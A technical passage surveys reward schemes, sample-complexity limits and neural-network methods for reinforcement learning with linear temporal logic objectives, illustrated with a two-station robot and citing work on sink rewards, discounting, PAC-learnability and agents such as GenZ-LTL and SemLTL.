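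They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, averaging five runs for each value of $\zeta$. When $\zeta$ was low, the agent almost always reached the sink on the first chain, so Q-learning gave both actions the same estimated value. Their tool, Mungojerrie, chooses at random among actions with equal estimates, and the resulting policy satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. As $\zeta$ rose, the estimate for $a$ fell, and once it was distinguishable from the estimate for $b$, the satisfaction probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for $a$ reached 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

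The jump occurs because the difference is so small. With 20 accepting transitions on the first chain and $\zeta = 0.5$, the chance of missing the sink would be $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million. The theorem applies to exact values, but a learner with 20,000 episodes cannot detect a difference that small.

With suitable settings, the method worked on 21 small models, including the two on which the Rabin rewards fail. A model checker that knew the transition probabilities confirmed the satisfaction probabilities that the learner had found. The largest environment had 122 states.

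### Paying before the sink

The sink delays the reward. At $\zeta = 0.99$, a run takes 100 accepting transitions on average to reach the sink. The slow robot needs four steps per round trip, so it receives its only reward after about 400 steps. At $\zeta = 0.9999$, the delay is about 40,000 steps.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, keep the lottery but pay 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not it leads to the sink. The run stops at the sink, so the total is finite. Because each accepting transition ends the run with probability $1-\zeta$,

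$$\Pr(\text{reach the sink}) = (1-\zeta) \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}].$$

The two versions therefore rank policies identically. At $\zeta = 0.99$, "slow" now has a value of 100 and "fast" has a value of about 4.5. The robot now receives its first reward when it first reaches P.

The lottery can also be removed. The run survives $i$ accepting transitions with probability $\zeta^i$, so the agent can instead stay in the ordinary product and earn 1 for the first accepting transition, $\zeta$ for the second, $\zeta^2$ for the third, and so on. The discount applies only when the agent earns a reward, so the time between accepting transitions does not reduce later rewards. The faster route through the lift therefore no longer has an advantage.

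### Discounting that depends on the state

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already arrived at nearly the same scheme from the other direction. It is the Büchi version of the discounting they later used for a single Rabin pair. With $B$ as the set of accepting states of the product, the reward and the discount at a state $z$ are

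$$R(z) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma_B & z \in B \\ 0 & z \notin B \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \Gamma(z) = \begin{cases} \gamma_B & z \in B \\ \gamma & z \notin B. \end{cases}$$

They prove that if $\gamma$ and $\gamma_B$ both approach 1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ approaches 0, the value of every positional policy approaches its satisfaction probability. The proof bounds two errors. An accepting run loses value before it reaches the set of states where it settles, and between visits to accepting states after that. Both losses vanish if $\gamma$ approaches 1 fast enough relative to $\gamma_B$. A rejecting run that settles after $m$ steps can earn at most $1 - \gamma_B^{m}$, which vanishes as $\gamma_B$ approaches 1.

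The condition on the ratio removes the dependence on frequency. If the two factors were equal, the scheme would be ordinary discounting with the reward scaled by $1-\gamma$, and the lift policy would again have the highest value. The table compares the robot's three policies, starting at D, with rewards on the accepting transition from D to P.

| | Always slow | Always fast | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
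| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward 1, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| Reward 1, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 5.25 | 3.35 | 8.77 |
| Average reward | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Sink, $\zeta = 0.99$ | 1 | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| Two discounts, $\gamma_B = 0.99$, $\gamma = 0.99999$ | 0.997 | 0.045 | 0.899 |

Bozkurt and colleagues used the discount factors in the last row in two grid-world experiments of 100,000 episodes each. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. In the first task, it had to reach and stay in one of two kinds of safe cell without entering an unsafe one, and the product had 80 states. The shortest route carried a 0.2 risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the learned policy took a detour that succeeds with probability 1. In the second task, the robot had to go back and forth between a charger and a baby, and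 fetch an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this task's formula had 47 states, and the product had 940.

### Why the second discount should stay below 1

Setting $\gamma = 1$ means that waiting doesn't reduce the return, and it makes the scheme identical to the sink. The true values are then fine, but a learner may not find them. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of each state equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. At the bottom of the stairs, where the robot earns nothing and stays forever, the equation with $\gamma = 1$ becomes $V(S) = V(S)$, which every number solves.

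Xuan and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses between an accepting loop, whose value must be 1, and a loop that never accepts. A solution that assigns 2 to the second loop satisfies every equation but leads the agent to the wrong action. They prove that the solution is unique if $\gamma < 1$, or if $\gamma = 1$ and every state in a component where the policy settles without accepting has the value 0. They found that at least four later papers using the scheme allow $\gamma = 1$. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) raises the same problem for dynamic programming, which computes values from known probabilities.

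The starting values can determine whether this does harm. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if every estimate starts at 1, undiscounted Q-learning may never lower any of them. But if a table of estimates starts at 0, the entry for the stairs stays at 0 because nothing raises it.

### Several accepting sets

The robot gets one reward per round trip because its automaton merges the visits to D and P into one recurring goal. A generalised Büchi automaton can keep them separate, with one accepting set for each station. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023) assign rewards for such automata by keeping a list of the sets still to be visited, which they call the accepting frontier. The list starts with every set. Entering a set on the list earns a reward $r$ and removes that set. When the last set is removed, the list is refilled with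 all the others. The robot therefore gets a reward at every arrival, but nothing more for standing at D until it has been to P.

The discount is $\eta$ when the agent earns a reward and 1 otherwise. For $\eta$ close enough to 1, the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest satisfaction probability, which is

$$\frac{1-\eta}{r} \cdot V,$$

where $V$ is the best expected return. At $\eta = 0.99$, this expression gives 1 for always going slow and 0.08 for always going fast. The figure for "fast" is higher than under the sink because the robot now collects nine rewards on average before it falls.

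The theorem behind this guarantee states only that the discount factor must be close enough to 1, but the discount must also apply at rewards alone, because a constant discount would send the robot into the lift. The guarantee does not cover approximation by neural networks, as Hasanbeig and colleagues note. The 2019 version of the work, *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening), proves convergence for finite state spaces but offers only experiments for continuous ones.

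The policy also has to depend on what is on the list. In some generalised Büchi automata, the current state doesn't determine the list, though Hasanbeig and colleagues state that the list depends only on that state. Suppose the robot has to pass through a hall between D and P, and the automaton's state records only whether the robot is at D, at P or elsewhere. In the hall the state is always "elsewhere", but the list contains P if the robot has just left D, and D if it has just left P. A deterministic policy based only on the hall and "elsewhere" always turns the same way, so the robot visits only one station infinitely often. Adding the list to the product state fixes this but makes the product larger.

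### Average reward without restarts

The sink and discounting schemes generally need episodes that restart the agent, because otherwise its automaton may stay in a trap, where the agent learns nothing more. In 2026, Kazemi and colleagues published an average-reward scheme for an agent that learns in a single unbroken run. It is limited to environments in which the agent can get from every state to every other, and to "absolute liveness" properties, which remain satisfied when any finite history is added at the start. $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$ and $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$ qualify, but $\mathsf{G}\neg s$ does not. The stairs also violate the requirement that the agent can get from every state to every other.

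Under these conditions, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. The lift's trade-off between succeeding often and succeeding surely cannot arise, because no mistake is permanent. An average-reward learner can receive a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, provided that mistakes in the automaton can also be undone. To make them reversible, Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton to its initial state, leaves the environment unchanged and gives a negative reward $c$. A parking robot that commits to $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$ while it is still at D can then reset its automaton and try again.

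The penalty stops the agent from collecting a few accepting transitions, resetting and starting over forever. If resets make up a fraction $q$ of steps in the long run, they lower the average reward by $|c|q$, while accepting transitions raise it by less than 1. Let $q_{\min}$ be a lower bound on this fraction for all positional policies that keep resetting. Any $c$ below $-1/q_{\min}$ then makes every such policy worse than one that never resets. The result concerns positional policies in the product. A robot with unlimited memory could park for one step, leave, reset, park for two steps, leave, reset, and so on. Its average reward would approach 1 even though it would keep leaving P forever.

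Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward scheme with the sink method and the two-discount-factor method on environments and formulas that meet their scheme's conditions. For each method and example, they drew 200 combinations of settings and trained with each for 10 million steps, never restarting the environment. On many examples, neither older method learned a successful policy with any combination. On every example, the average-reward scheme reached satisfaction probability 1 with some of its combinations.

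When they allowed the older methods to restart and tuned all three by hand, the advantage disappeared. Over ten examples, each method was fastest on three, and they tied on one. On a 16-state frozen lake, the average-reward scheme took 1.0 seconds, the sink took 20.2, and the two discount factors took 9.9. On a grid with 1,296 states, the average-reward scheme took 16.4 seconds, compared with 3.5 for the sink and 3.1 for the two discount factors. Restarting is easy in a simulator, so the case for the average-reward scheme is strongest for a machine that has to learn while it runs.

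The same approach can add a second goal, such as using as little energy as possible while satisfying the formula. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends away from a place that it must visit infinitely often. Its long-run average reward can reach 1 if it makes the visits ever rarer, but this requires unlimited memory. With finite memory, the average can only get arbitrarily close to 1. Kazemi and colleagues give the agent the outside reward most of the time, but with a small probability at each step they start a penalty that lasts until the next accepting transition. In all seven of their test cases, the learned policy satisfied the formula with probability 1 and came close to the best possible outside reward.

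### The parameter and the wait for a reward

Each scheme works once a parameter passes a threshold that depends on the environment. The bound for $\zeta$ uses the gap $\delta$ between the two best satisfaction probabilities and the number $f_{\max}$ of accepting transitions that can precede a failure. The threshold for $\gamma$ depends on a similar gap, and the threshold for the reset penalty depends on how rarely a policy can reset. Computing these quantities requires the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't have. Shao considers existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical because it is unclear how to choose their parameters and because they need so much experience.

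Suppose "fast" causes a fall only once in a thousand crossings. Its satisfaction probability is still 0, but at $\zeta = 0.99$ it reaches the sink with probability 0.83, so it would beat a safe alternative that can be reached only with probability 0.8. At $\zeta = 0.9999$ that probability drops from 0.83 to 0.05. In practice people try settings until something works. In Kazemi and colleagues' hand-tuned runs, a reset penalty of 1 was enough in eight of the ten examples, but one needed 2 and another used 150. They could check each result with a model checker, which is not possible when the environment is really unknown.

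A parameter can also become more extreme during training. Le and colleagues proved that an agent can learn, in the limit, an optimal policy for any LTL formula by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems derived from their average-reward translation. The right parameter doesn't need to be known in advance, but the agent never learns whether it has passed the threshold.

Choosing an extreme value from the start also has drawbacks. With the sink, raising $\zeta$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the reward a hundred times rarer. Giving a reward at every accepting transition removes that delay, but the differences between policies then appear only over very long runs, and value estimates converge slowly when the discount factor is close to 1.

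None of these schemes helps an agent that has not yet taken an accepting transition. If reaching the first one requires a particular sequence of ten moves, each with four options, an agent that moves at random finds it with probability $4^{-10}$, about one in a million, on each attempt. Until then every reward is 0, whatever the parameter, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Longer formulas tend to make this worse, because the automaton may have to pass through many states before it reaches an accepting transition. Rewarding progress through the automaton can help, and much of the work with neural networks is about how to do this.

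## What can be learned from a finite amount of experience

Better rewards can speed up learning, but for most LTL formulas nobody can say in advance how much experience will be enough, whatever the rewards or the learning algorithm.

### A guarantee and a fall that defeats it

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee is a promise about what a learner achieves with a stated number of samples. The user picks a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The learner observes $N$ steps of the environment and returns a policy $\pi$, and the promise is that

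$$\Pr\Big(\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi'}(\varphi) - \varepsilon\Big) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta,$$

where the outer probability is over the samples. The number $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions. It may not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

Discounted rewards allow such guarantees. Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step until it falls, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If it never falls, its expected discounted reward is 100. If it falls with probability one in a million at each step, the expected discounted reward is about 99.99, so a learner that overlooks the fall loses only about 0.01.

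Satisfaction probabilities, by contrast, can change greatly when a transition probability changes slightly. Suppose "slow" has a hidden flaw and causes a fall once in a million crossings. A robot that always goes slow then satisfies its formula with probability 0 instead of 1. To rule out the flaw with 95% confidence, the learner needs about 3 million crossings without a fall, the smallest $N$ for which $(1 - 10^{-6})^N \le 0.05$. After 100,000 crossings, a flawed robot would still have a 90% chance of never having fallen. Ruling out a fall once in a billion crossings would take 3 billion crossings, and since the hidden probability can be any positive number, no fixed $N$ is enough to rule out every such flaw.

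This robot doesn't yet break the PAC guarantee. If both "fast" and "slow" eventually lead to a fall, every policy has satisfaction probability 0, so every policy is optimal, even though the learner is badly wrong about how good its policy is. The guarantee breaks if there are two slow routes, one along the wall and one along the railing, and exactly one of them has the flaw. The two possible buildings look the same to the learner until the first fall. A robot that never falls must eventually stop using the flawed route, and one that keeps crossing must keep using at least one slow route. So any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings add up to at most 1. The best policy for each building achieves 1, so for $\varepsilon < 1/2$, no policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in both.

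### The finite-horizon theorem

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that almost every formula has this problem. They showed that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that there is a number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any history decide whether the formula holds. For example, $p \wedge \mathsf{X}p$ is finitary with $H = 2$, and "no fall in the first 100 steps" is also finitary. The theorem excludes $\mathsf{G}\neg s$, $\mathsf{F}d$, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$, $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}d$, the request formula and the two-station robot's formula.

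The proof uses pairs of environments. In the simplest pair, the agent starts in a state $g$ with two actions, and either action leaves it there with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, one action leads to a state $h$ and the other to a state $q$, and the agent cannot leave either state once it arrives. The two environments differ only in which action leads to $h$. The best policy for each environment satisfies the formula $\mathsf{F}h$ with probability 1, but any single policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1.

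The chance of seeing no exit from $g$ in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$. A learner that has seen no exit returns a bad policy with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two environments. To meet the guarantee in both, it therefore needs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

At $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 2.3 million samples, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. It holds even for a learner that can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

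Yang and colleagues extend the bound to other formulas that aren't finitary. Each such formula has a history that repeats a block of labels forever, but after any number of repetitions, some other continuation would change whether the formula is satisfied. For the two-station robot, the block is $d, p$. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but the robot can still fall after any number of round trips. The proof puts the labels $d, p$ on the waiting loop at $g$ and on a loop at $h$, and the label $s$ on $q$. The agent then satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches $h$, so learning the formula is as hard as learning $\mathsf{F}h$. For $\mathsf{F}d$, repeating the block forever violates the formula, but a later visit to D would satisfy it. In general, such blocks come from the formula's Rabin automaton, which must have an accepting cycle that can lead to a rejecting one, or a rejecting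 cycle that can lead to an accepting one.

For a finitary formula, an automaton on finite words determines within $H$ steps whether the formula holds. Giving a reward of 1 when it holds turns the task into a fixed-horizon reward problem, for which PAC algorithms already exist. These algorithms can still need a very large number of samples, because the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

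Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning algorithms, which combined five reward schemes, including the sink and the two discount factors, with three standard learning rules. In the two-action environment, they lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and allowed up to 100,000 samples. For each $p$, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller $p$ required more samples. Results in a grid world were similar. A user who doesn't know $p$ therefore can't tell whether a given run has been long enough.

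### Why translating into rewards does not help

Discounted rewards have PAC algorithms, so translating the formula into a discounted reward might get around the theorem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies which translations preserve optimality, meaning that every optimal policy for the new objective is also optimal for the old one, whatever the transition probabilities. In his thesis, Jothimurugan, a co-author, repeats the paper's results on discounted and average rewards for a fixed environment.

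They then also let the translation change the environment, provided that the learner can simulate the new environment without knowing the original's transition probabilities. Forming the product MDP is one such change, and adding the sink with a suitable $\zeta$ is another. A third replaces several discount factors with a single one by ending the run with some probability wherever the original discount was stronger than the new one.

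A PAC learner finds only nearly optimal policies, so a PAC guarantee requires the translation to be robust as well as to preserve optimality. In a robust translation, policies close enough to optimal for the reward are also close to optimal for the formula. Alur and colleagues proved that no robust translation into discounted rewards exists, even for $\mathsf{G}\neg s$, if each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the old one. A small change in the transition probabilities changes a discounted value only slightly, and a robust translation would give the formula the same stability. But raising a fall probability from 0 to one in a million can turn the best policy into the worst. Alur and colleagues left open whether a translation could succeed by using an unbounded number of old steps for each new one.

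The translation by Le and colleagues is robust, but it produces an average-reward objective, which is just as sensitive to tiny probabilities and therefore has no PAC algorithm either.

### Learning without a deadline

One response is to keep the formula and give up the fixed number of samples, as Le and colleagues do with their sequence of discounted problems in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. At stage $k$, the discount factor is $1 - 1/k$, and the probability that the algorithm fails to come within $1/k$ of the best value is at most $1/k^2$. The sum of $1/k^2$ over all stages is finite, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

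The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewards and instead guesses the smallest transition probability. At stage $k$, it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least $2^{-k}$, and it also sets $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to $2^{-k}$. If the least likely transition has a one-in-a-million chance, the assumption is correct from stage 20 on. Once $2^{-k}$ is also smaller than the gap between the best and second-best policies, any policy within $2^{-k}$ of the best is optimal. Again, only finitely many stages fail.

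The theorem of Le and colleagues already gives optimal policies from some stage on, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as convergence in value only and call their own result stronger. The new result differs in tying that stage to properties of the environment itself. In the worst case the stage can come very late. For three states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the proven minimum gap is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, and $2^{-k}$ falls below this only at stage 58. The new theorem also covers only known target states. For a general formula, the targets are the accepting end components, which the learner would have to identify as well.

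A version with some practical adjustments did far better than the worst case. On nine standard benchmarks, the policy stopped improving at a median of stage 2. On one of them, the upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm had the best policy long before the bounds could show it. Even tight bounds are not proof, because they rely on the current guess, and there may be a rarer transition that has not yet been observed.

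### Knowing something about the environment

A PAC guarantee becomes possible with the right outside information, such as a minimum probability for every possible outcome. If the designer knows that this minimum is 0.01, then 299 slow crossings without a fall rule out a fall with 95% confidence. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger used such a minimum in a 2019 algorithm for reaching a target. Yang and colleagues point out that this algorithm can also run within a time limit and return a policy together with the $\varepsilon$ it can guarantee, although that $\varepsilon$ may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

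Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, assume an upper bound on a different number, the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$. Under a fixed policy, this is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of length $T$ visits every state of some inescapable component twice. For an MDP, $T$ is the largest such value over all positional policies. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it is below 100 steps for the ordinary two-station robot but about 6 million for the robot with the hidden flaw. The bound therefore gives the learner a limit on how long a rare event can stay hidden.

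Their algorithm estimates the environment from its samples but optimistically treats every action it has tried fewer than $k$ times as leading straight to success. The best policy for this estimate keeps trying such actions until none are within reach. For a suitable $k$, the final policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the policy is more than $9\varepsilon$ from the best for at most $\widetilde{O}(|S|^3 |A|\, T^3/\varepsilon^4)$ steps.

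The number of samples required is polynomial but large. Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid with a trap, where the agent had to visit two cells infinitely often. The product had 12 states and $T$ was 19. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the best, yet the formula for $k$ gives about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The run took around 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal, so the formula's $k$ is probably much larger than necessary.

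A minimum transition probability also bounds $T$, but very loosely. Knowing only that no transition in this grid has a probability below 0.2 gives a bound of about 22 billion steps, whereas the true value is 19.

Fu and Topcu proposed an earlier PAC algorithm in 2014, for a learner that knows which transitions are possible and how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state. The list of possible transitions is enough to show that the slow route is flawed, however rare the fall, but it isn't enough in general. Suppose one action leads to success with probability $2p$ and to failure with probability $p$, another does the reverse, and both otherwise leave the agent where it is. Both actions have the same possible outcomes, so the list can't distinguish them, and the learner needs more samples to tell them apart as $p$ gets smaller.

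*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample bounds for recurrence objectives with a constraint, assuming the learner can sample any action in any state. It leaves the extension to omega-regular objectives for future work.

All these algorithms answer the original question, but their answers are only as reliable as the value they are given for the smallest probability. A designer may know that value for a simulator, because someone wrote it into the code, but would have to guess it for a real staircase.

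### Changing the objective

The remaining responses give the formula a meaning that depends less on the distant future. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator expires after a random time. If "always" lasts a thousand crossings on average, the flawed slow robot satisfies "never fall" with probability about 0.999, and a robot that always goes fast satisfies it with probability about 0.01. The learner can easily tell these apart. But 0.999 is the probability that the slow robot doesn't fall before "always" expires, and its probability of never falling at all is still 0.

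Finite-trace logics interpret formulas over finite histories, but these histories can be arbitrarily long. If the agent succeeds as soon as some finite part of its history satisfies the formula, the task is to reach a target eventually, and the impossibility theorem still applies. The task becomes learnable when the designer also fixes the episode length.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, gave a general condition for PAC-learnability that applies to objectives assigning a number to every infinite history. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an $H$ such that any two histories with the same first $H$ steps have values within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Every such objective is PAC-learnable, because the learner can ignore everything after step $H$. For a discounted sum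 of rewards between 0 and 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $H = 917$ is enough. If a program can compute the objective to any desired accuracy, the learner also needs only a finite amount of computation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary in general. For LTL formulas it agrees with the 2021 theorem, because a formula's value is always 0 or 1, and such an objective is uniformly continuous exactly when the formula is finitary.

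Yang and colleagues used the test to show that discounted reward machines, geometric LTL and the scheme with two discount factors are all PAC-learnable. In 2021 they had conjectured that a wider group of schemes with fixed parameters, including the sink, is PAC-learnable. The conjecture is false for the sink without discounting. In the two-action environment with the formula $\mathsf{F}h$, the probability of reaching the sink equals the probability of reaching $h$ for every $\zeta$, so the same lower bound applies.

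A learnable substitute for a formula can also hide the flaw that made the original hard to learn. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999, always going slow has a value of 0.997 whether or not it causes a fall once in a million crossings.

Whether that matters depends on how the robot will be used. If it will be retired after 10,000 crossings, "no fall in 10,000 crossings" may be all the designer wanted, and the flaw lowers the probability of meeting that requirement only from 1 to 0.99. In a fleet of 10,000 such robots, however, about a hundred would fall on the stairs.

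## Neural-network agents trained with automata

The reward schemes and their proofs assume finitely many states, but a physical robot's position, speed and joint angles are real numbers. No table can hold a value for every combination, so learners for such robots use neural networks that take the state as input and output an action or an estimated value. A network can generalize from one state to similar ones, but the proofs' guarantees no longer hold.

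Convergence proofs for Q-learning rely on a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In a neural network, changing the weights to correct one value also changes many others. The proof for the sink requires a gap between the two highest satisfaction probabilities. A robot that can choose any motor torque may have no such gap, because it has infinitely many policies and their satisfaction probabilities can come arbitrarily close to the best.

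Rewards also become much harder to find by chance. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) describes a cart-and-pole task whose automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition earns a reward. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, failed to learn a useful policy in 100 million steps with any of five random seeds.

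### The automaton state as an input

The learner runs the automaton alongside the environment, so it can give the network the current automaton state as extra inputs, typically one number per automaton state, with 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. For a two-station robot on a real floor, the input could be its two coordinates followed by $(0, 1, 0)$ for "wait for $p$". Halfway between the stations, which way the robot turns should depend only on those three numbers. If the automaton is limit-deterministic, the network also needs an output for each available $\varepsilon$-transition.

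### Replaying each step in every automaton state

Suppose the robot reaches P before visiting D. Its automaton stays in "wait for $d$", so the robot earns no reward. But the robot's movement doesn't depend on the automaton, so the same step would have earned a reward if the automaton had been in "wait for $p$".

Counterfactual replay makes use of this. After a step from $x$ to $y$, the learner computes the next automaton state $\delta(q, \lambda(y))$ and the reward for every automaton state $q$, and stores all the results as experience. The robot's step to P gives three transitions:

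- From "wait for $d$", the automaton stays where it is and the reward is 0.
- From "wait for $p$", the automaton takes the accepting transition and the reward is 1.
- From the trap, the automaton stays in the trap and the reward is 0.

Replaying the robot's steps in other automaton states lets the network learn that P is valuable in "wait for $p$" before the robot has visited the stations in the right order. The idea comes from work on reward machines. It suits learners like Q-learning, which can learn from steps that their current policy would not have produced. But replaying steps still gives no reward if the robot has never reached P.

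### Subgoals and hindsight

An agent can learn more from failed attempts if it knows where it was supposed to go. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, extract this information from a deterministic Büchi automaton. For each automaton state, their algorithm finds the transitions into states from which the automaton can never accept, and the safety condition is to avoid those transitions. The other transitions out of the state give the subgoals, whose coordinates are inputs to the network. In the state "wait for $p$", the safety condition is to stay off the stairs and the subgoal is the location of P.

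The algorithm then uses hindsight experience replay, a technique from 2017. If the robot heads for P but ends up three metres away, the learner stores the attempt a second time as if that spot had been the goal. The network can then learn from failed attempts as examples of reaching other locations, and it gradually learns to reach any location, including P.

A second network estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have at any future step, an idea from reachability analysis. The agent picks the action with the highest value among those with a predicted margin above 0.

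The experiments used a point mass, a simulated quadcopter and a four-legged robot with eight joints, with five tasks each and 5 million training steps. The new algorithm's success rates ranged from 60% to 100%. The first baseline, which combined counterfactual replay with extra rewards for progress through the automaton, succeeded in less than 4% of test episodes in 14 of the 15 cases. The second baseline, which trained a separate policy for each subgoal, did about as well as the new algorithm on most tasks without obstacles, but its success rate never exceeded 15% on tasks with obstacles.

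One of the five tasks was the two-station task, in which a robot must visit two places in turn forever while avoiding an obstacle. An episode counted as a success if the robot completed at least one round trip in 1,000 steps without touching the obstacle. The three robots succeeded in 62.5%, 82.5% and 77.5% of episodes, and both baselines always failed.

Manganaris and colleagues also tested the algorithm with parts removed or replaced. Without hindsight replay, average success over the four finite tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When the safety network predicted a discounted sum of violations instead of the smallest margin, success on the tasks with obstacles fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. Their convergence proof covers only finitely many states and actions. The algorithm also cannot handle $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$, which has no deterministic Büchi automaton.

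### One network for many formulas

A network trained on one automaton generally needs retraining when the formula changes. The alternative is to give the network the formula as an input and train it on many formulas, with the aim that it will also work on new ones. LTL2Action (2021) rewrites the formula after every step into what remains to be satisfied and feeds the result to the network. DeepLTL (2025) instead searches the automaton for sequences of labels to reach and avoid, and feeds those to the network.

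Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, simplify this further. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the network only the current subgoal, which consists of one label to reach and a set of labels to avoid. During training, the agent practises randomly chosen subgoals and never sees a whole formula. When it receives a formula, it proceeds as follows:

1. Build the Büchi automaton and search it for paths that lead to a cycle containing an accepting state.
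2. List the labels that would advance the automaton along such a path, and the labels that would take it off every such path.
3. Pursue the subgoal with the best combination of estimated value and estimated safety.
4. If the subgoal takes much longer than subgoals took in training, give up and try another.

GenZ-LTL can also simplify the agent's observations. In one test environment, a robot moves among coloured zones and has a separate distance sensor for each colour. The method merges these readings into two, one for the zone to reach and one for the nearest zone to avoid. The network's inputs then don't depend on which colours the formula names, so a new formula produces inputs much like those in training. This requires the sensors for different labels to work in the same way.

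On four complex formulas in the zone environment, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of episodes, DeepLTL in 87%, and two other methods in 70%. On tasks that never end, GenZ-LTL broke a safety requirement in at most 7% of episodes, and DeepLTL in up to 39%.

Pursuing one subgoal at a time can fail when an early choice limits later ones. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) give the example of two rooms that each contain a parcel. One room also contains a hammer and the other a wrench, and the agent can't leave a room once it has entered. The task is to pick up a parcel and then a specified tool. An agent that knows only "get a parcel" can't tell which room to choose, so if the task is equally likely to require either tool, the agent can succeed at most half the time.

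Their method, SemLTL, solves this by describing the rest of the task to the network. It uses the translation by Esparza and colleagues, in which automaton states are themselves formulas. From these formulas it computes two kinds of numbers:

- The first measures how much a label would help right now. For $\mathsf{F}d \wedge \mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$, the method treats the two parts as independent true-or-false variables, and one of the four combinations makes the formula true, which gives 0.25. Reading $d$ leaves $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$, which gives 0.5, so the label $d$ scores $+0.25$.
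- The second measures how important one label will be after another. Here $p$ gets the maximum score of 1 after $d$, so the network can take P into account while the robot is still heading for D.

SemLTL builds only the automaton states that the run visits. For one family of formulas on a letter grid, the full automata had 1,072 states on average, but SemLTL built about seven per episode and succeeded 91% of the time. LTL2Action succeeded 12% of the time, and DeepLTL failed to choose its first action within ten minutes. On small formulas, SemLTL and DeepLTL performed nearly equally well. Abate and colleagues did not compare SemLTL with GenZ-LTL.

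SemLTL's training reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state, with ordinary discounting. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that this reward is biased. The two-station robot prefers the lift under this scheme.

### How well the agents handle unseen formulas

*SpecRLBench* (2026), whose designers also developed GenZ-LTL, compares five methods in 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments. Besides the methods above, the comparison includes GCRL-LTL, which plans a route through the automaton for an agent that can reach individual goals, and RAD-embeddings, which trains a network to summarise whole automata. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, first for formulas like those in training and then for unseen ones.

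| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 → 1 | 58 → 4 | 37 → 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 → 66 | 85 → 63 | 90 → 82 |
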